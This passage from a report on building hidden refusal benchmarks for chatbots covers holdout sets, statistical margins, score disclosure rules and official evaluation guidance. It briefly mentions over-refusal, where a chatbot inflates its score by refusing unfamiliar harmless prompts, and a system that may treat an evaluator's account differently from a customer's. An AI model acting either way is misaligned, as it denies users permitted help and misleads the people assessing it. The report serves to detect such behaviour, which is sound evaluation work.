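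In the evaluator's own sets, each writer contributes 20 harmful prompts. If results on prompts by the same writer have a correlation of 0.02, the 1,800 prompts give only as much information as about 1,300 independent ones, and the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect grows from 3 points to about 3.5. With 30 writers producing 60 prompts each, the equivalent number would fall to about 830. The evaluator should use many writers with a few prompts each, and estimate the correlation from the reference models' results. The blocks of the shifted holdout are smaller, so the test can reliably detect a gap between one block and the same-source holdout only if the gap is at least about 5.4 points.

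Asking for several responses to each prompt takes less work than writing new prompts, but it helps less. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of items from its expected accuracy on all similar items. The evaluator needs the expected accuracy, since customers won't send these particular 1,800 prompts. By the formula above, if the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.6, five responses to each of 1,800 prompts give about as much information as 2,650 single responses to unrelated prompts, which is less than 50% more than one response to each prompt would give.

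Repeated responses are more useful for learning how a chatbot fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study that ran each task five times, notes that two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. One may always fail on the same tasks, a pattern its developer can try to fix, while the other fails on different tasks each time. The evaluator could learn this from repeated responses to 300 of its prompts.

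### Who sees the scores, and when to replace prompts

A holdout wears out faster when the developer gets frequent or detailed scores, so the evaluator fixes a budget in advance.

| Set | What the developer learns before release | What everyone learns at release | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | Everything | Everything | None |
| Same-source holdout | Pass or fail | Score to the nearest point, with its margin | One check and one final run per release |
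| Shifted holdout | Nothing | Score to the nearest point, with its margin | One final run per release |
| Both reserves | Nothing | Nothing | No use on closed models |

To pass the check, the chatbot has to refuse at least 90% of the harmful prompts and answer at least 90% of the harmless ones. If the chatbot fails, the developer may improve it but can't ask for another check. The evaluator publishes the final result whether the chatbot passes or fails. These rules prevent a developer from repeating the check until it gets a result it can advertise.

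Coarse answers, such as the Ladder's or the findings that Google's evaluators pass on, reveal less about a holdout, so pass-or-fail checks use it up more slowly than published scores do. By the same worst-case formula, four pass-or-fail results on 1,800 unrelated prompts would widen the guaranteed margin for the developer's next model from 3.2 points to 4.2. Four scores rounded to the nearest whole point would widen it to 7.8.

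Readers need the published score, so the evaluator has to replace prompts as well as limit the scores. It follows three rules:

- After each release, it retires a third of each holdout and fills the gap from the matching reserve.
- It replaces the whole same-source holdout if a new model from the same developer does about 3.5 points better on the older two-thirds than on the fresh third. At a refusal rate of about 90%, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.
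- It replaces any prompts that turn up online, or that have passed through a developer's ordinary servers without a binding promise not to store them. A secure enclave would avoid the second problem.

The developer receives the retired prompts and its chatbot's responses, so it has actual failures to work on. The evaluator then publishes the prompts so outsiders can check the quality of a test that was secret while it was in use.

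Publishing the shifted holdout means its topics and styles are no longer new. After a few releases, developers would have trained on them, and the set would have become a second same-source holdout. The shifted reserve therefore uses different topics, languages and styles. This makes the shifted scores of two releases hard to compare unless the evaluator also runs the older chatbot on the new prompts.

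The reserves last for only three releases, so the evaluator has to keep commissioning prompts. Because later writers may produce harder or easier prompts than the original group, the evaluator should run the reference models on each new batch before using it.

### Reading the results

The table shows four possible results, as percentages of harmful prompts refused. For sets of this size, chance can move the gap between two scores by about two points either way.

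| Pattern | Practice set | Same-source holdout | Shifted holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Only the shifted holdout low | 95 | 94 | 78 |
| Both holdouts low | 95 | 85 | 83 |
| Holdouts higher than practice | 88 | 93 | 92 |

When all three scores are high, there is no sign that practice inflated the score, and the refusals carry over to the new content in the test. They may not carry over to other content or hold against an attacker who adapts to each refusal. Leaked holdouts could produce the same scores, though a leak of the older same-source prompts should produce a gap between the scores on those prompts and on the fresh third. The harmless prompts matter most here. If the chatbot answers 95% of them in the same-source holdout but only 70% in the shifted one, its 93% partly reflects a tendency to refuse unfamiliar prompts.

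If a chatbot scores low only on the shifted holdout, the different content is the likely cause, because tuning to the practice set would normally also have raised the practice score above the same-source holdout score. The exception is when a developer has used a language model to generate thousands of variants of the practice prompts and trained the chatbot on them. This could raise both scores on the ten old topics and do little for other topics. Most people wouldn't call that cheating, since the chatbot really has become safer on the old topics, but the shifted score would still be the better guide to how it handles others.

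Comparing the three blocks narrows down the cause of a drop. If the drop is all in the language block, the evaluator should check its automated judge before attributing the drop to the chatbot, because misgraded Khmer answers also create a gap. Khmer speakers need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

When scores on both holdouts are low, the practice score is misleading, usually because of exposure, tuning or lucky selection. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone which of these happened or whether anyone meant to mislead. The developer may have used the practice set in the ordinary way.

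If the holdout prompts are harder than the practice prompts, a chatbot's score can drop just as it would from overfitting. Random assignment makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely at first, but later batches may be harder. Evaluators can't correct for this by simply subtracting the reference models' drop from the tested chatbot's, because a chatbot near the top of the scale loses fewer points when the prompts get harder. Suppose the reference models refuse 80% of the practice prompts and 75% of the holdout prompts, while the tested chatbot drops from 95% to 85%. Under the item response formula described for AILuminate, the extra difficulty that takes a reference model from 80% to 75% would take the chatbot from 95% to about 93%, which accounts for less than 2 of its 10 lost points. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by choosing reference models with scores close to the tested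 chatbot's.

Holdout scores above the practice score are strange, and tuning to the practice set can't explain them. The first thing to check is whether the evaluator ran all three sets on the same chatbot version, with the same filters and judge. If the reference models also do better on the holdouts, the holdouts are easier. If only this chatbot does, the developer may have seen the hidden prompts, or its system may treat the evaluator's account differently from a customer's. The evaluator could test for different treatment by sending some retired prompts from an ordinary account.

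### Reporting the result

A report on such a test could be quite short:

> The evaluator tested version 3.1 of the chatbot in May, with the filters that customers get. The chatbot refused 95% of the harmful prompts in the practice set (±1.2 points), 94% in the same-source holdout (±1.3) and 84% in the shifted holdout (±2.0). Within the shifted holdout, it refused 91% on new topics, 89% in new styles and 72% in new languages. It answered 96%, 95% and 91% of the harmless prompts in the three sets, respectively. Each set has 1,800 harmful and 1,800 harmless prompts by 90 writers, and the margins allow for similarities between prompts by the same writer. The developer could read only the practice set. Before release, all it learned about the holdouts was that the chatbot had passed the same-source check. Its contract forbids it to store the hidden prompts. The only other models that had processed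 them were reference models on the evaluator's own computers. People checked 200 of the automated judge's verdicts in each set and agreed with 97%. The developer paid a fee that did not depend on the result. The test used single requests, so it does not show how the chatbot responds to a person who keeps rewording a request after a refusal.

The 72% is the most important number in this report, and a single average over all the prompts would have hidden it.

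### Official guidance

Official guidance supports most of the statistical choices in this design, but says much less about building a hidden refusal test.

The US document, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft in the version NIST released for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to the Princeton comment, the draft focuses on what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. It covers measures of uncertainty, the number of trials per item and properly qualified claims, all of which fit the report above.

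The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and transcripts, which would reveal the prompts in a hidden test. The evaluator could instead publish each prompt's result under a code number, with an anonymous number for the prompt's writer, so that others can recalculate the margins. It could then publish the transcripts once it retires the prompts.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They must also test their safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks. The refusal test above would meet only part of that requirement, because it has no live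 attackers.

The code calls for "internal validity", which roughly means that the results are accurate for the test as run. The glossary in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, gives examples of how to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and keeping test data out of training through separate splits and canary strings. None of these is a fixed requirement, and the glossary gives no minimum sample size.

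Under the code, during the full assessment before release, a company may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs without express permission. During monitoring after release, it may do so to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it may not train on them without permission. The company's staff could therefore read every prompt in a holdout used after release and adjust the filters accordingly, even without training on the prompts. An evaluator that wants to reuse its prompts should ask for the pre-release rule to apply at both stages.

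Companies must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Losing five prompts out of 1,800 does no harm, and the evaluator can retire them. The code's focus on systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, is a bigger limitation. It gives much less attention to many subjects in an ordinary refusal benchmark, such as harassment of a former partner.

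The newest document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the EU. The network released it as advice for outside evaluators around a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's document recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items and keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. But it does not cover refusal tests, red teaming, how to build a new test, or how to interpret the results.

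The network suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute numbers of items matter more. The rule needs care when an evaluator applies it to refusals. With a benchmark of 1,000 harmful prompts, keeping a quarter would leave 250 for the final score, enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of about 81%. In the design above, evaluators tune on the practice set and keep 1,800 harmful prompts for each final score.

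ISED's post, also part of the network's work, comes closest to this design. It proposes holding back part of a benchmark and using the score on that part as a control for contamination. How much to hold back is an open question, but ISED suggests a large proportion because developers can use the published items to generate more training data. The evaluator here withholds 80% of its prompts. This wouldn't help much if all the hidden prompts resembled the published ones, since training on generated variants would raise the hidden score too. It is at least as important that some hidden prompts cover topics, languages and styles missing from the practice set.
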